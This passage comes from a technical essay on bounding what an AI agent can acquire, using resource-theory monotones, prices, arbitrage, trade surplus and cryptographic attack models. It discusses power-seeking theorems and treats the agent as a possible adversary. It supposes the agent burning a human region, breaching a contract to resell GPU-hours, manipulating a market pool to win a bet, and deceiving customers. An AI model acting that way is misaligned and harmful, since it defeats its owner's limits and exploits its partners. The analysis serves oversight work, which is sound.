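Suppose there are two regions of four cells each and the agent starts with no energy. Humans live in the first region, which has no Xs and a weight of 0. The second region has four 0s and a weight of 1. The agent's best strategy is to burn every cell in the human region and use the energy to turn all four 0s into 1s, for a score of 4. If it couldn't burn cells in the human region, it could at best burn two of the 0s in the second region and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. Whether the human region is burned therefore depends on a single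 entry in the list of free operations. The total number of unburned cells and energy units is a monotone, but it limits the universe as a whole, not the agent's share of it.

### Thorstad's objections

A reader can accept the proofs and still doubt what they imply about real AI systems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) addresses the claim that AI agents are likely to seek power to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that an agent may find money useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

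Thorstad makes five objections to theorems of this kind and applies all of them to Benson-Tilsen and Soares:

- **The theorems establish a different claim.** They show that an agent will sometimes move resources from one region to another. Moral philosophers have long discussed such tradeoffs, and nothing in the theorems shows that the transfers would be large enough to disempower humanity.
- **The agent is both wise and foolish.** It is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet its preferences are too simple to include reasons against doing so.
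- **The model ignores the designers.** Someone has to choose the weight on the human region, and Thorstad sees no reason why they wouldn't make it large.
- **The threat may be easy to remove.** Designers could put an upper bound on the agent's utility, or tell it to ignore actions that humans would probably judge catastrophic.
- **The agent has no morality.** The results may not apply to an agent that understands why such transfers are wrong and cares about it.

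Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer the objection about designers. Giving the human region a large weight doesn't make the agent leave it alone. The agent turns as many cells there as it can into 1s and burns others, so that at most one 0 remains. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would be unlikely to get it. Thorstad objects that this argument relies on further claims that the theorems don't support, such as that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also limit their conclusion to powerful agents that maximize a utility function, and suggest not building such agents as one solution. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what designers are likely to build.

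An owner who wants to limit an agent's resources doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because Thorstad's objections are about what an agent would choose to do, while a monotone limits everything it could do. For this purpose, the more important gap in the model is that the theorems assume a cheap lunch exists, which depends on the free operations the modeler has to supply. If the owner's claim is about what the agent can obtain, the list of free operations should include bank robbery whenever the agent can commit it, even if the agent has the scruples Thorstad describes.

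### Models with owners and prices

Searches of the preprint literature turned up no published resource theory of an AI agent in a market. The closest is *A Foundation for Ledger Structures* (Nester, 2020), which presents a resource theory with owners for cryptocurrency ledgers. Nester starts from an ordinary resource theory, such as one for baking bread, and attaches an owner to every good. Each owner can perform every conversion in that theory on the goods they own. They can also transfer any of these goods to any other owner, and the model doesn't require payment in return.

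Nester proves that the theory with owners has the same mathematical structure as the theory without them. In one example, Carol gives dough to Alice and Bob, who bake it in their ovens and give her the bread. In another, Alice and Bob lend Carol their ovens and she bakes the bread herself. The theory treats these two histories as equal, which is convenient for recording what happened to goods, but it doesn't limit what any one owner can acquire. If the example agent's client has $1,000, the money can pass to the agent with nothing given in return. The agent's dollars are therefore not a monotone, but the total held by all owners is, as long as no operation creates dollars. Nester leaves open who has to authorize a transfer, which an owner setting a cap needs to know. To model trade, one would have to replace the free transfers with exchanges, such as the client's $5 for the agent's report.

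Prices play a larger role in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (2026), which studies how resources should flow down a hierarchy of agents. It assumes a graph of permitted conversions between types of resource. To rule out buying a resource, converting it and selling the result at a higher price, it requires the price of r to be at least the price of r′ whenever the graph permits converting r into r′. For one-to-one conversions, this inequality is the condition for an additive monotone. Conversion takes place only if the two prices are equal. The prices therefore limit conversion, but only once someone has specified the graph.

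*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) uses a different kind of limit. Its agent divides a single resource among several uses and reinvests the returns. The resource can grow, so the amount held is not a monotone. Qian instead limits how much a signal can add to the growth rate, which is at most the mutual information between the signal and the state of the world, a measure of how much the signal reveals. For example, if a bet on a fair coin returns double the stake, an agent that knows every result in advance can turn $100 into $800 in three rounds, and no agent can do better at those odds. The bound replaces a list of conversions with an assumption that the odds apply to a stake of any size, although an actual bookmaker would probably stop taking bets from an agent that always won.

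### Matching the source to the claim

In all of these models, the modeler has to list what the agent can do before doing any mathematics. The source of that list must match the claim that the limit is meant to support.

Posted prices are the right source for a claim that the agent cannot profit from trading at today's prices, and that claim holds only until a price changes. A claim about what the operator may lawfully do requires the legal list. A claim that agents of this kind rarely exceed some amount requires records of their behavior, which give an estimate of a frequency, not a monotone.

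A claim about what the agent can obtain, however it behaves, needs the most inclusive list of free operations. The modeler has to include everything the software permits, what other parties would give in return, and anything comparable agents have managed to do. In the example, this includes getting $20 by complaining. If the provider pays only once, the modeler can treat the payment as a voucher in the starting bundle, and the agent's maximum rises from $125 to $145. If it pays every time, there is no maximum to the dollars the agent can obtain.

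A contractual ban doesn't justify leaving an operation off this list. Suppose the provider stops making such payments and the client stops buying reports. According to the legal list, the agent can then never hold more than its original $100. But it can still breach the provider's contract by selling its ten GPU-hours on the marketplace, and end up with $120. An owner who promises that the agent cannot exceed $100 is therefore wrong unless the promise covers only lawful actions.

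## Testing whether a chosen set leaves any limit standing

A finished list of free operations doesn't show what the agent is unable to do. Each operation may look harmless by itself while a combination of them removes every limit. Coecke and colleagues note that a resource theory is only interesting if some operations are not free, and that this can be hard to check when the modeler has specified only a generating set. The test takes three steps:

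1. Write down each operation as a change in the agent's bundle.
2. Work out what all combinations of these operations can do.
3. Look for a monotone that is higher on the bundles the owner wants to rule out than on the starting bundle.

### From operations to prices

Turning 2 GPU-hours into 1 report changes the example agent's bundle (d, g, r) by (0, −2, +1). Buying a GPU-hour for $3 changes it by (−3, +1, 0). A plan's total effect is the sum of the changes from its steps.

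The second step is the difficult one, because there are infinitely many combinations. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* points out that a Petri net specifies a resource theory in this way. A Petri net is a diagram of a system in which each event uses up some tokens and produces others. Algorithms can decide whether a Petri net can reach a given state, but in the worst case their running time grows extremely fast with the size of the net.

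Additive monotones avoid this problem, because the modeler only has to check each operation once. Suppose a dollar has price p_d, a GPU-hour p_g and a report p_r. The modeler must find non-negative prices at which no operation raises the total value of the agent's goods, which gives one linear inequality for each operation. At least one price must be positive, because a monotone that is always zero doesn't limit anything. Ordinary linear programming software can solve this problem even for thousands of operations.

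The owner can also construct a monotone from any quantity they care about, even one that free operations can raise. Gonda and Spekkens, in *Monotones in General Resource Theories*, take the highest value of the quantity among everything that can be obtained for free from a given resource. If a → b, the agent can reach from a everything it can reach from b, so the highest value can't be greater for b than for a. For the number of reports, this value is the lowest valid limit, but computing it requires knowing which bundles the agent can reach. Prices may give a looser limit, but anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic per operation.

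### Why a longer list is safer

If a free set G contains every operation in a free set F, then every monotone for G is also a monotone for F. To prove this, suppose M is a monotone for G and an operation in F turns a into b. That operation also belongs to G, so M(a) ≥ M(b).

The modeler can apply this *inclusion rule* by comparing lists of operations. The longer list has the larger free set if every operation on the shorter list also appears on the longer one or can be made by combining operations on it.

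A limit can be wrong if the owner leaves out an operation the agent can perform. Suppose the example agent can sell GPU-hours for $2.50 each. An owner who overlooks this sale will set the limit at $100, although the agent can reach $125. If the agent can't make the sale but the owner lists it anyway, the limit will be $125, which is too loose but still valid.

A modeler who doesn't fully understand an operation can therefore replace it with a more generous one. If the cloud provider may charge anything from $2.80 to $3 for a GPU-hour, the modeler should list a purchase at $2.80. This covers the higher prices, because an agent that can buy for $2.80 can also discard 20 cents to end up as if it had paid $3. If the provider gives a discount only to accounts holding at least $200, the modeler can list the discounted price for every account. The resulting model is simpler than the real market,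 and any limit it places on the agent also holds in the real market.

Physicists rely on the inclusion rule when they prove impossibility results about entanglement with a larger set in place of LOCC, the operations available to Alice and Bob. Chitambar and Gour describe two such sets:

- *Non-entangling operations* never turn an unentangled state of the system they act on into an entangled one.
- *Separable operations* meet the same condition even when they act on only part of a larger system.

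Every LOCC operation is separable, and every separable operation is non-entangling, so an impossibility proof for either set also covers Alice and Bob.

A larger set is most useful if it is easy to analyze and still close to the original. In some models of coherence, researchers can use semidefinite programming, a generalization of linear programming, to decide which conversions the largest free set allows, but not which ones the physically motivated set allows. Chitambar and Gour report that adding a condition to the largest set makes it a better approximation of the physical one, and that semidefinite programming still works. An owner could likewise start with very generous prices and tighten them only if the resulting limit is too loose to be useful.

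### How one more operation can remove every limit

Each operation on the list adds an inequality that the prices must satisfy, so adding operations can eliminate monotones but never create them. A free set is *trivial* if none of its monotones distinguishes the bundles the owner wants to limit. For instance, if the list includes moving dollars from any account to the agent's, and other accounts hold unlimited money, no limit on the agent's dollars remains. The model is then safe only in the sense that it has no guarantees that could be false.

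Coecke and colleagues give an example in which a single addition to the free set makes every operation free, at least approximately. Suppose an agent can perform any reversible quantum operation and discard any part of a system for free. If it also has an unlimited supply of completely mixed states, in which all alternatives are equally likely, there are still operations it cannot approximate. With an unlimited supply of any other state, it can approximate every quantum operation.

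This is because any other state contains some order. The agent can use reversible operations to concentrate the order of many copies in a few systems, bringing them very close to pure states. Chitambar and Gour note that pure states, used as auxiliary systems, are enough to carry out any quantum operation.

It doesn't matter how little order each copy contains, because the agent can use as many copies as it likes. Likewise, it doesn't matter how small the profit on a trade is if the agent can repeat the trade without limit.

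### Prices for the example agent

The agent's original operations require only that no price is negative and that p_r ≤ 2p_g. These conditions allow the monotones d, g and g + 2r. The trades below are similar to those in the previous section, but the marketplace and the client now pay more.

Letting the agent buy GPU-hours at $3 each adds the condition p_g ≤ 3p_d. GPU-hours are no longer a monotone, and neither is g + 2r, because both assign dollars a price of zero and so increase when the agent makes this purchase. A dollar can't have a price of zero, since the other two prices would then have to be zero too. The modeler can therefore set p_d = 1 and express the other prices in dollars. A GPU-hour can have any price from 0 to 3, and a report any price from 0 to twice that of a GPU-hour.

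Dollars are still a monotone, with the prices (1, 0, 0), because no operation produces them. But the old cap of 10 GPU-hours no longer holds, because the agent can spend $99 on 33 more and hold 43. At the prices (1, 3, 6), the starting bundle (100, 10, 0) is worth 130, so the agent can now hold at most 43 GPU-hours or 21 reports.

Letting the agent sell GPU-hours on the marketplace for $2.50 each adds the condition p_g ≥ 2.5p_d, so the price of a GPU-hour must now be between $2.50 and $3. Dollars alone are no longer a monotone, and the owner can only limit weighted totals such as d + 2.5g or d + 3g. The total d + 2.5g starts at 125, so the agent can never hold more than $125, an amount it can reach by selling all ten of its GPU-hours.

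**Selling reports at $5.50.** The client adds the condition p_r ≥ 5.5p_d. Since a report can't be worth more than two GPU-hours, the lowest possible price of a GPU-hour rises to $2.75. Nobody has offered $2.75 for a GPU-hour, but that is what it earns as half of a report. The prices (1, 3, 6) still work:

- buying a GPU-hour changes the total value by −3 + 3 = 0;
- writing a report changes it by −6 + 6 = 0;
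- selling a GPU-hour changes it by −3 + 2.50 = −0.50;
- selling a report changes it by −6 + 5.50 = −0.50.

These prices limit the agent to $130. To find the lowest limit on dollars, the modeler keeps p_d at 1 and chooses the other prices to make the starting bundle worth as little as possible. The best prices are (1, 2.75, 5.50), which limit the agent to $127.50. The agent can reach this limit by writing five reports and selling them for $27.50 in total.

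The limit and the plan match because of linear programming duality. If the agent could divide all goods as finely as it liked and carry out operations in any order, even before it had their inputs, the lowest limit derived from prices would always equal the most a plan could achieve. For an actual agent, the limit is still valid, but the agent may be unable to reach it.

*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* proves a related formula for conversion rates. Under certain technical conditions, the best rate at which many copies of x can be turned into copies of y is the lowest value of f(x)/f(y) over all additive monotones f. Here, the best rate is $2.75 per GPU-hour. An agent with only one GPU-hour and no money can get only $2.50 for it, because writing a report takes two GPU-hours.

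**Selling reports at $9.** If the client raises its price to $9, the conditions become

9p_d ≤ p_r ≤ 2p_g ≤ 6p_d.

This is possible only if p_d = 0, which makes the other prices zero as well, so no additive monotone has a nonzero price. The inequalities, read from right to left, also show how the agent can exceed any limit. It can turn $6 into 2 GPU-hours, these into 1 report, and the report into $9. Each round gains $3, so after n rounds an agent that started with $100 has $(100 + 3n), without using its original GPU-hours.

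The table lists the possible prices when a dollar has a price of 1, and the most of each good the agent can hold starting from (100, 10, 0). GPU-hours and reports come in whole units.

| Trades available | GPU-hour price | Report price | Most dollars | Most GPU-hours | Most reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 or more | 0 to twice a GPU-hour | $100 | 10 | 5 |
| buy GPU-hours at $3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to twice a GPU-hour | $100 | 43 | 21 |
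| also sell GPU-hours at $2.50 | 2.50 to 3 | 0 to twice a GPU-hour | $125 | 43 | 21 |
| also sell reports at $5.50 | 2.75 to 3 | 5.50 to twice a GPU-hour | $127.50 | 43 | 21 |
| sell reports at $9 instead | none | none | no limit | no limit | no limit |

As the client's price rises from $5.50 to $9, the limits disappear abruptly once it passes $6. At exactly $6, the prices (1, 3, 6) are the only ones left, and the agent can still hold no more than $130. At $6.01, the agent gains one cent per round and can repeat the round forever, so there is no limit. An owner whose model has the client paying $5.95 would calculate a limit of $129.75, but that limit would not hold if the real price were six cents higher. So it helps to calculate both the limit and how far each price can move before the last monotone disappears.

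### No profit, no arbitrage

When the search for prices fails, there is always a plan that explains why. Mathematicians call a result of this kind a *theorem of the alternative*. Suppose the list contains finitely many operations, each with a fixed effect on the bundle, and the agent can also discard goods freely. Then exactly one of the following is true:

- there are non-negative prices, not all zero, at which no operation raises the total value of the agent's goods;
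- there is a combination of operations whose total effect is to increase every good.

Both can't be true, because a combination that increases every good would raise the total value at any such prices, but none of its steps can raise it. Showing that one of them must be true is harder. Each possible total effect can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per good. Since the agent can combine and repeat operations, these points form a cone with its tip at zero. If the cone doesn't enter the region where every good increases, a flat plane through zero separates the two, and its slope gives the prices.

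When the client pays $9, the agent can end up with more of every good. It completes four rounds to earn $12, spends $9 of that on 3 GPU-hours, and uses 2 of them to write a report. It has then gained $3, 1 GPU-hour and 1 report.

The theorem is simpler for an agent that can buy every good. If the agent can repeatedly make a profit in dollars, it can spend some of that profit to increase its other goods too. Conversely, a combination that increases every good includes a profit in dollars. So with unlimited trade at fixed prices, the agent has a nonzero additive monotone only if it cannot make a profit. This is awkward for its owner, because people often deploy agents in markets to make a profit.

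The conclusion depends on both conditions. A client who wants only a few reports limits the profit, which the next section covers. Some goods may also not be for sale. Suppose the agent also holds ten single-use approval codes, which no operation on the list can produce. The number of codes remains a monotone however much money the agent makes. An owner who can't limit the agent's dollars may still limit what it does with them by requiring a code for each large payment.

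Finance has a closely related theorem. An *arbitrage* is a set of trades that costs nothing, can't lose money and may make some. In a market with finitely many possible outcomes and no trading costs, there is no arbitrage exactly when someone can assign a positive price to a dollar in each outcome so that these prices are consistent with the price of every traded asset. Suppose a ticket paying $1 if it rains tomorrow costs $0.40, and a ticket paying $1 if it stays dry costs $0.50. Buying both costs $0.90 and pays $1 whatever the weather. No consistent prices exist, because the two tickets together would have to be worth $0.90 to match the market and $1 because one of them is certain to pay (ignoring overnight interest).

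The finance version requires every price to be positive, but an owner needs only one positive price. For example, suppose the agent finds a way to write reports without using GPU-hours, but nobody will buy the reports. The agent can then produce more of them without giving up any other resource, so a report's price must be zero, but the limit on the agent's dollars still holds.

Economists often assume that arbitrage opportunities disappear quickly, because traders who exploit them move prices until the profit is gone. In this model, prices stay fixed however much the agent trades. The model therefore errs toward overestimating what the agent could gain, as the inclusion rule recommends, but it can show no limit where the actual market would impose one.

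### An agent too poor to start

Even when the client pays $9, not every agent can grow. If the provider and the marketplace trade only whole GPU-hours, and the client buys only whole reports, an agent with $5 and nothing else can buy one GPU-hour but can't afford a second. It therefore never writes its first report, and the best it can do is keep its $5.

An agent can repeat the profitable round without limit exactly when V = d + 3g + 6r is at least 6. If V is below 6, the agent has no reports and at most one GPU-hour, so it can't write or sell a report. It can only discard resources, buy a GPU-hour, which doesn't change V, or sell one, which lowers V by 0.50, so V never reaches 6. If V is at least 6, the agent has a report or can obtain one, and after selling it for $9 it can keep repeating the round.

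A function that assigns 0 to every bundle with V below 6 and 1 to every other bundle is therefore a monotone. It is the one of Coecke and colleagues' 0/1 functions that indicates whether the agent can obtain a single report. The smaller of V and 6 is a more informative monotone. It shows, for example, that an agent with $5 can never hold more than $5.

Neither monotone is additive. Two agents with $3 each are both below the threshold, but together they have $6 and can escape it. Coecke and colleagues call this kind of effect an economy of scale, in which two copies of a resource can be converted although one copy can't. An additive monotone can't represent such a threshold. It would have to value $1,000 at 100 times as much as $10. But an agent with $10 can turn it into $1,000, so $10 must be worth at least as much as $1,000, which is possible only if dollars are worth nothing.

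*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* shows that an agent may be unable to convert x into y even if every additive monotone is at least as high for x as for y. Under a technical condition, which the example satisfies, the agent can make the conversion, but it may need three kinds of help: converting many copies at once, using a catalyst that it returns unchanged, and consuming a small additional amount of some resource, which the paper calls a seed. All additive monotones for the $9 market are zero, so they don't show what an agent with $5 is unable to do without this help.

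A borrowed report, for instance, would act as a catalyst. The agent with $5 could sell it for $9, spend $6 on two GPU-hours, write a replacement, return that to the lender and have $8 left. The threshold therefore holds only if nobody lends the agent anything, a condition that the section on credit examines.

The threshold also depends on goods coming in whole units. If the agent could buy, write and sell in hundredths, it could turn 6 cents into 0.02 GPU-hours, use those to write 0.01 of a report, and sell that for 9 cents. The smaller the units, the less money the agent needs to start. If everything could be divided without limit, any agent that started with something could grow.

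The threshold is of limited practical use to an owner, because any agent that can do the job it was deployed for is above it. The example agent starts with a total of 130, far above the threshold of 6. An owner could keep it below the threshold by giving it only $5, but then it couldn't write a single report.

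## Trade with other agents

In the earlier examples, the cloud provider sold GPU-hours to anyone at a posted price of $3 each, regardless of its stock or preferences. Real trading partners can negotiate the price, run out of stock or refuse to trade. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* notes that x → y can also mean that a market exists where one can exchange x for y, or that someone prefers x to y. These two meanings are connected when the agent trades with a partner, because the agent can exchange x for y only if someone who has y would rather have x.

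To represent trade, the modeler includes the agent's partners in the system and lists their holdings next to the agent's. An exchange then moves goods within this joint system, and the system's monotones apply to the agent and its partners together.

### A limit on the total is not a limit on one member

As in Nester's theory of ledgers, the total number of dollars held by all parties is a monotone, but the number held by the agent is not. If the example agent has $100 and its client has $1,000, a payment from the client raises the agent's balance and leaves the total at $1,100.

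An additive joint monotone M is the sum of a part for the agent and a part for everyone else. Since the sum can't rise,

M_agent(end) − M_agent(start) ≤ M_others(start) − M_others(end).

The agent can gain at most what the others lose. If nothing limits their losses, the only bound on what the agent can end up with is the total that everyone holds. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for traders on a blockchain, a shared ledger that runs programs called smart contracts. The proofs, verified by the Lean proof checker, show that no sequence of moves lets an adversary gain more than the value of all the tokens that honest users and contracts hold. The model assumes that nobody can create or destroy tokens.

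This gives a limit of $1,100 for an agent with one client, but the limit is too high to be useful for an agent that deals with thousands of companies. A useful limit requires a minimum on how much the others keep.

### Comparative advantage

The agent can also gain from trade without its partner losing anything. Suppose an agent and its partner each have 12 hours of working time. The agent needs 2 hours to write a report and 4 to compile a dataset. The partner needs 4 hours for a report and 2 for a dataset.

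If the agent works alone and has r reports, s datasets and h hours left, the quantity 2r + 4s + h is a monotone. It starts at 12 and counts each good as the number of hours the agent needs to make it. But if the agent writes 6 reports, the partner compiles 6 datasets and they swap 3 reports for 3 datasets, each ends up with 3 of both. The agent's quantity then rises to 2·3 + 4·3 = 18. Either of them would have needed 18 hours to make these goods alone.

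Economists call the reason for this gain *comparative advantage*. A dataset takes the agent as long as two reports, but it takes the partner only half as long as one report. The gain depends on these ratios, not on whether the agent or the partner is faster. A partner that needed 12 hours for a report and 6 for a dataset would be slower at both, but it could still make 2 datasets and swap them for 2 reports, which would have taken it 24 hours to make itself. The agent would have 4 reports and 2 datasets, which would have taken it 16 hours to make without trading.

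With the original partner, one joint monotone is the number of reports plus datasets, plus half of all unused hours. When the agent writes a report or the partner compiles a dataset, 2 hours become 1 good and the total stays the same. When either does the job it is slower at, 4 hours become 1 good and the total falls by 1. The total starts at 12, so together they can make at most 12 goods.

The table shows the agent's own quantity and how the joint total divides between the two. The last row replaces the 3-for-3 swap with a harder bargain.

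| Stage | Agent holds | Partner holds | Agent's 2r + 4s + h | Agent's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| After specializing | 6 reports | 6 datasets | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| After swapping 3 for 3 | 3 reports, 3 datasets | 3 reports, 3 datasets | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| After swapping 3 reports for 6 datasets | 3 reports, 6 datasets | 3 reports | 30 | 9 | 3 |

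The agent's share of the joint total stays at 6 in the first three rows because the monotone gives a report and a dataset the same weight, and the agent and its partner swap them one for one. If this rate were fixed, like a posted price, the agent could never get more than 6 goods. But the partner has no reason to insist on it. It could make at most 3 reports in its 12 hours working alone, so it loses nothing by trading all of its datasets for 3 reports. A modeler who doesn't know what rate the two will agree on has to work out the worst rate the partner would accept.

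### Customers who each buy once

When the client bought any number of reports at $9 each, the example agent could earn unlimited dollars because it made a $3 profit on each report. Suppose instead that 40 customers each buy one report at $9 and then stop.

The modeler can treat an unserved customer as a good that the agent uses up by making a sale. Let c be the number of unserved customers, and give each a price of $3, the profit on one report. Then d + 3g + 6r + 3c is an additive monotone. Its first three terms use the same prices as before, so only the sale of a report needs a new check. A sale brings in $9 and uses up a report priced at $6 and a customer priced at $3, so the total changes by 9 − 6 − 3 = 0.

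An agent that starts with only $60 has a total of 60 + 3·40 = 180, so it can never hold more than $180. It can reach this amount by serving every customer. The customers pay $360, of which the agent gives the provider $240 for 80 GPU-hours and keeps $120. If the agent started with the original bundle of $100 and 10 GPU-hours, the limit would be $250.

Limited demand therefore restores a limit that unlimited demand had removed, but the new limit holds only if there are no more than 40 customers. Ten more customers would raise it by $30, and if customers come back every month, c is no longer a monotone.

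### Prices that move

The profit can end before demand runs out, because large purchases usually raise the price, an effect that traders call *price impact*. This effect is easy to calculate for automated market makers, which are smart contracts that trade with anyone. Each holds a pool of two goods and sets the exchange rate by a formula. In the common version that Bartoletti and colleagues analyze, the formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant.

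Suppose a pool holds 100 GPU-hours and $300, and charges no fees. Trades must keep the product of the two amounts at 30,000, and a very small purchase costs $3 per GPU-hour. If the agent buys 20 GPU-hours, 80 are left, so the pool must now hold 30,000/80 = $375. The agent pays $75, compared with $60 at a fixed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Buying 50 GPU-hours would cost $300, buying 80 would cost $1,200, and no amount of money would buy all 100.

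If customers will buy any number of reports at $9, but this pool is the only source of GPU-hours, an agent that starts with $60 can hold at most $75.15. We can show this by valuing a report at $9 and a GPU-hour at half of that, $4.50. At these prices, writing or selling a report doesn't change the combined value of the agent's and pool's holdings, and trades with the pool only move value between them. The total starts at 60 + 300 + 4.50·100 = $810.

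The pool always keeps part of this. The product of its reserves is fixed, so their total value is lowest when its dollars and its GPU-hours are each worth √(4.50 × 30,000), or about $367.42. The pool therefore always holds at least about $734.85, which leaves at most $75.15 for the agent. The agent can reach $75.15 by buying 18 GPU-hours for $65.85 and selling 9 reports for $81. It needs two rounds to do this because it starts with only $60. A tenth report would cost more to write than the $9 it would sell for.

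Bartoletti and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a general method. The person writing the proof guesses a function that gives the most the adversary can still gain from each state of the system, then shows that no move increases the adversary's wealth by more than it lowers the function. In resource-theory terms, the adversary's wealth plus this function is a monotone of the joint system. They prove that such a function exists whenever there is a largest possible gain. In the example, the function starts at about $15.15, the difference between the pool's starting value and its lowest possible value.

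Other people's trades can raise the limit on an adversary's gain. In one of the paper's examples, a pool holds 6 units each of two tokens, which are worth 4 and 9 per unit elsewhere. An adversary can pay in 3 units of the cheaper token, worth 12 in total, and take out 2 units of the more expensive one, worth 18. This gain of 6 is the most it can get while nobody else is trading.

Suppose another user has announced the same trade and is willing to accept as little as 1 of the more expensive token. The adversary trades first, so the user gets only 1 token, worth 9, for tokens worth 12. The user's trade moves the price, and the adversary then trades again and gains another 3. Its total gain is 9, of which 6 comes from the pool and 3 from the user. Traders call this a *sandwich attack*, and the paper contains the first machine-checked proof that it is the best strategy in this setting.

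### What willing partners won't give up

Most partners have aims rather than a pool's formula, and these aims can also set a minimum on what they keep. A partner that trades voluntarily, and knows what it is giving and getting, won't end up worse off by its own standards.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies software agents that negotiate in this way. Each agent assigns a utility to every set of goods it might hold, and never accepts a deal that gives it a negative payoff. If the agents can also pay each other, they can reach the allocation with the highest total utility, although this may take deals that involve many agents and many goods at once. The highest total utility that the agents could still reach is a monotone, by the same construction that Gonda and Spekkens use, but their current total is not, because voluntary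 trade tends to raise it.

This limits the agent's gain. Each partner's utility is its dollars plus the dollar value it places on its other goods. For the agent, we count only dollars, because the owner wants to cap those. Let W be the total across the agent and its partners at the start, and W* the highest total that the joint system can reach.

1. Whatever trades take place, the total at the end is at most W*.
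2. No partner ends up worse off, so the partners together end with at least the utility they started with.
3. The agent's dollars at the end are therefore at most W* minus the partners' starting utility, which means that the agent gains at most W* − W.

The difference W* − W is the *surplus*, and the result is a *surplus bound*. The bound holds for any bargaining strategy because it requires only that the partners refuse trades that would leave them worse off.

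For example, suppose each of the 40 customers values a first report at $12 and has no use for a second, and the provider loses $1 by giving up a GPU-hour. Each report uses two GPU-hours, which are worth $2 to the provider, and is worth $12 to a customer, so it creates a surplus of $10. The surplus on 40 reports is $400, so an agent that starts with $60 can never hold more than $460. At the posted prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $9 per report, the customer gets $3 of each $10 surplus, the provider gets $4 and the agent gets $3, so the earlier limit was only $180. An owner who can't predict how well the agent will bargain has to use $460 as the limit.

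Competition can lower this limit. If another seller offers equally good reports at $10, informed customers won't pay the agent more than that, so the agent can gain at most $8 per report and its limit falls to $380. The owner also needs to know what a report is worth to the customers, who have good reason not to reveal it. Overestimating this value is safe, because it only loosens the limit.

The same reasoning shows that 30 was the highest possible value in the comparative advantage table. The partner would refuse any deal that left it with less than 12 by its own measure, 4r + 2s + h, because it could make the same goods alone and have time to spare. By the agent's measure, a report is worth 2, a dataset 4, and an hour of the partner's time 2, since the partner can compile half a dataset in an hour. The two start with 12 + 24 = 36 by this measure, and neither can raise the total by working.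 Of all the ways to leave the partner with 12 by its own measure, giving it 3 reports takes the least by the agent's measure, only 6, so at most 30 remains for the agent.

### Gifts, mistakes and deception

The surplus bound fails if a partner accepts a loss, for example when a customer who likes the agent's work adds a $50 tip. A modeler could count the customer's pleasure in giving as part of their utility, so that the customer isn't worse off, but the surplus would then have to include everything that anyone might enjoy giving away, and the bound would rule out very little.

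Mistakes have the same effect. A customer who types $90 instead of $9 pays $78 more than the report is worth to them. A partner can also misunderstand how a market works. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) discusses contracts that pay out on bets about a token's price and read that price from a pool. Anyone with enough money can move the pool's price and win the bet.

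The example agent could do this with the pool of 100 GPU-hours and $300. Suppose an insurer charges a $5 premium and promises to pay $50 if the pool's price rises above $4 per GPU-hour. An agent with $60 pays the premium and spends its other $55 on GPU-hours, which pushes the price to about $4.20. It collects the $50, sells the GPU-hours back to the pool for $55 and ends up with $105. The pool is as it was before. The insurer signed the contract willingly but assumed that the agent couldn't affect the price.

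This trick takes capital. The agent needs more than $46.41 to push the price above $4, so an agent that has only $40 after paying the premium can't do it alone. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore define the largest possible loss twice, once for adversaries who have only their own money and once for adversaries with unlimited money. The second definition covers flash loans, which borrowers take out and repay within a single transaction. (Slower kinds of lending raise further problems, which belong with credit.)

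Deception is harder to allow for, because the agent can change what its partners believe. A customer who thinks a worthless report is worth $12 will pay up to $12 for it. If the modeler calculates the surplus from what customers believe a report is worth, an agent can raise that surplus by persuading them that it is worth $200. An honest but persuasive agent would cause the same difficulty if its customers later regretted what they had paid.

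Once partners can make losing trades, the owner has to bound the agent's gains by how much the partners are able to lose. If the 40 customers have $500 each, the agent could in principle end up with $20,060. But if the customers' bank refuses to pay the agent more than $12 per customer, and nobody else can lose money to the agent, it can never hold more than 60 + 40·12 = $540, whatever it tells the customers. This is higher than the surplus bound of $460, but it holds even if the customers are poorly informed, as long as the bank's limit works.

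Measuring how often partners make gifts and errors requires records of deployed agents. The mathematics shows only that the limit disappears if even one gift of unlimited size is possible.

### Resource theories with dishonest parties

Cryptographers have long had to reason about systems whose members may misbehave. *Categorical composable cryptography* (Broadbent and Karvonen, 2022) expresses this reasoning as a resource theory. The resources are things that several parties share, such as a secret key or a communication channel. A protocol gives each party a process to carry out, and together these processes convert one shared resource into another. For example, the one-time pad, an encryption method, converts a secret key and a channel that eavesdroppers can read but not alter into a secure channel.

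The theory also covers parties that don't follow the protocol. An *attack model* lists, for each process, everything that could happen in its place. The list contains only the process itself if the party is honest, and every process if the party is malicious. A protocol is *secure* if every attack on it has the same result as some attack on the target resource, so an attacker can't achieve anything during the protocol that it couldn't achieve if the parties had the target resource from the start.

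Broadbent and Karvonen prove that protocols secure in this sense remain secure when parties run them one after another or side by side. Weaker definitions of security don't guarantee this. For example, physicists proved early versions of quantum key distribution secure, but later found that their definition didn't ensure the key was safe to use, because a leak of part of the key could compromise the rest.

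The outcome of an exchange depends on what the parties start with as well as what they do. The Diffie–Hellman protocol lets Alice and Bob agree on a secret key by exchanging public messages. It is secure if an eavesdropper, Eve, can read the messages but not replace them. If Eve can replace them, she can agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, so the protocol is insecure.

The theory also rules out some conversions. Two parties with only a communication channel can't make a secure *bit commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, if either might cheat. Three parties who can communicate only in pairs can't build a secure broadcast channel if any one of them might cheat. A sealed bid is a kind of commitment, and a public price list is a kind of broadcast, so traders can't get either securely from private messages alone.

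An owner could use this framework by treating the AI agent as the malicious party and its partners as honest. The framework would need at least three additions to cover trade.

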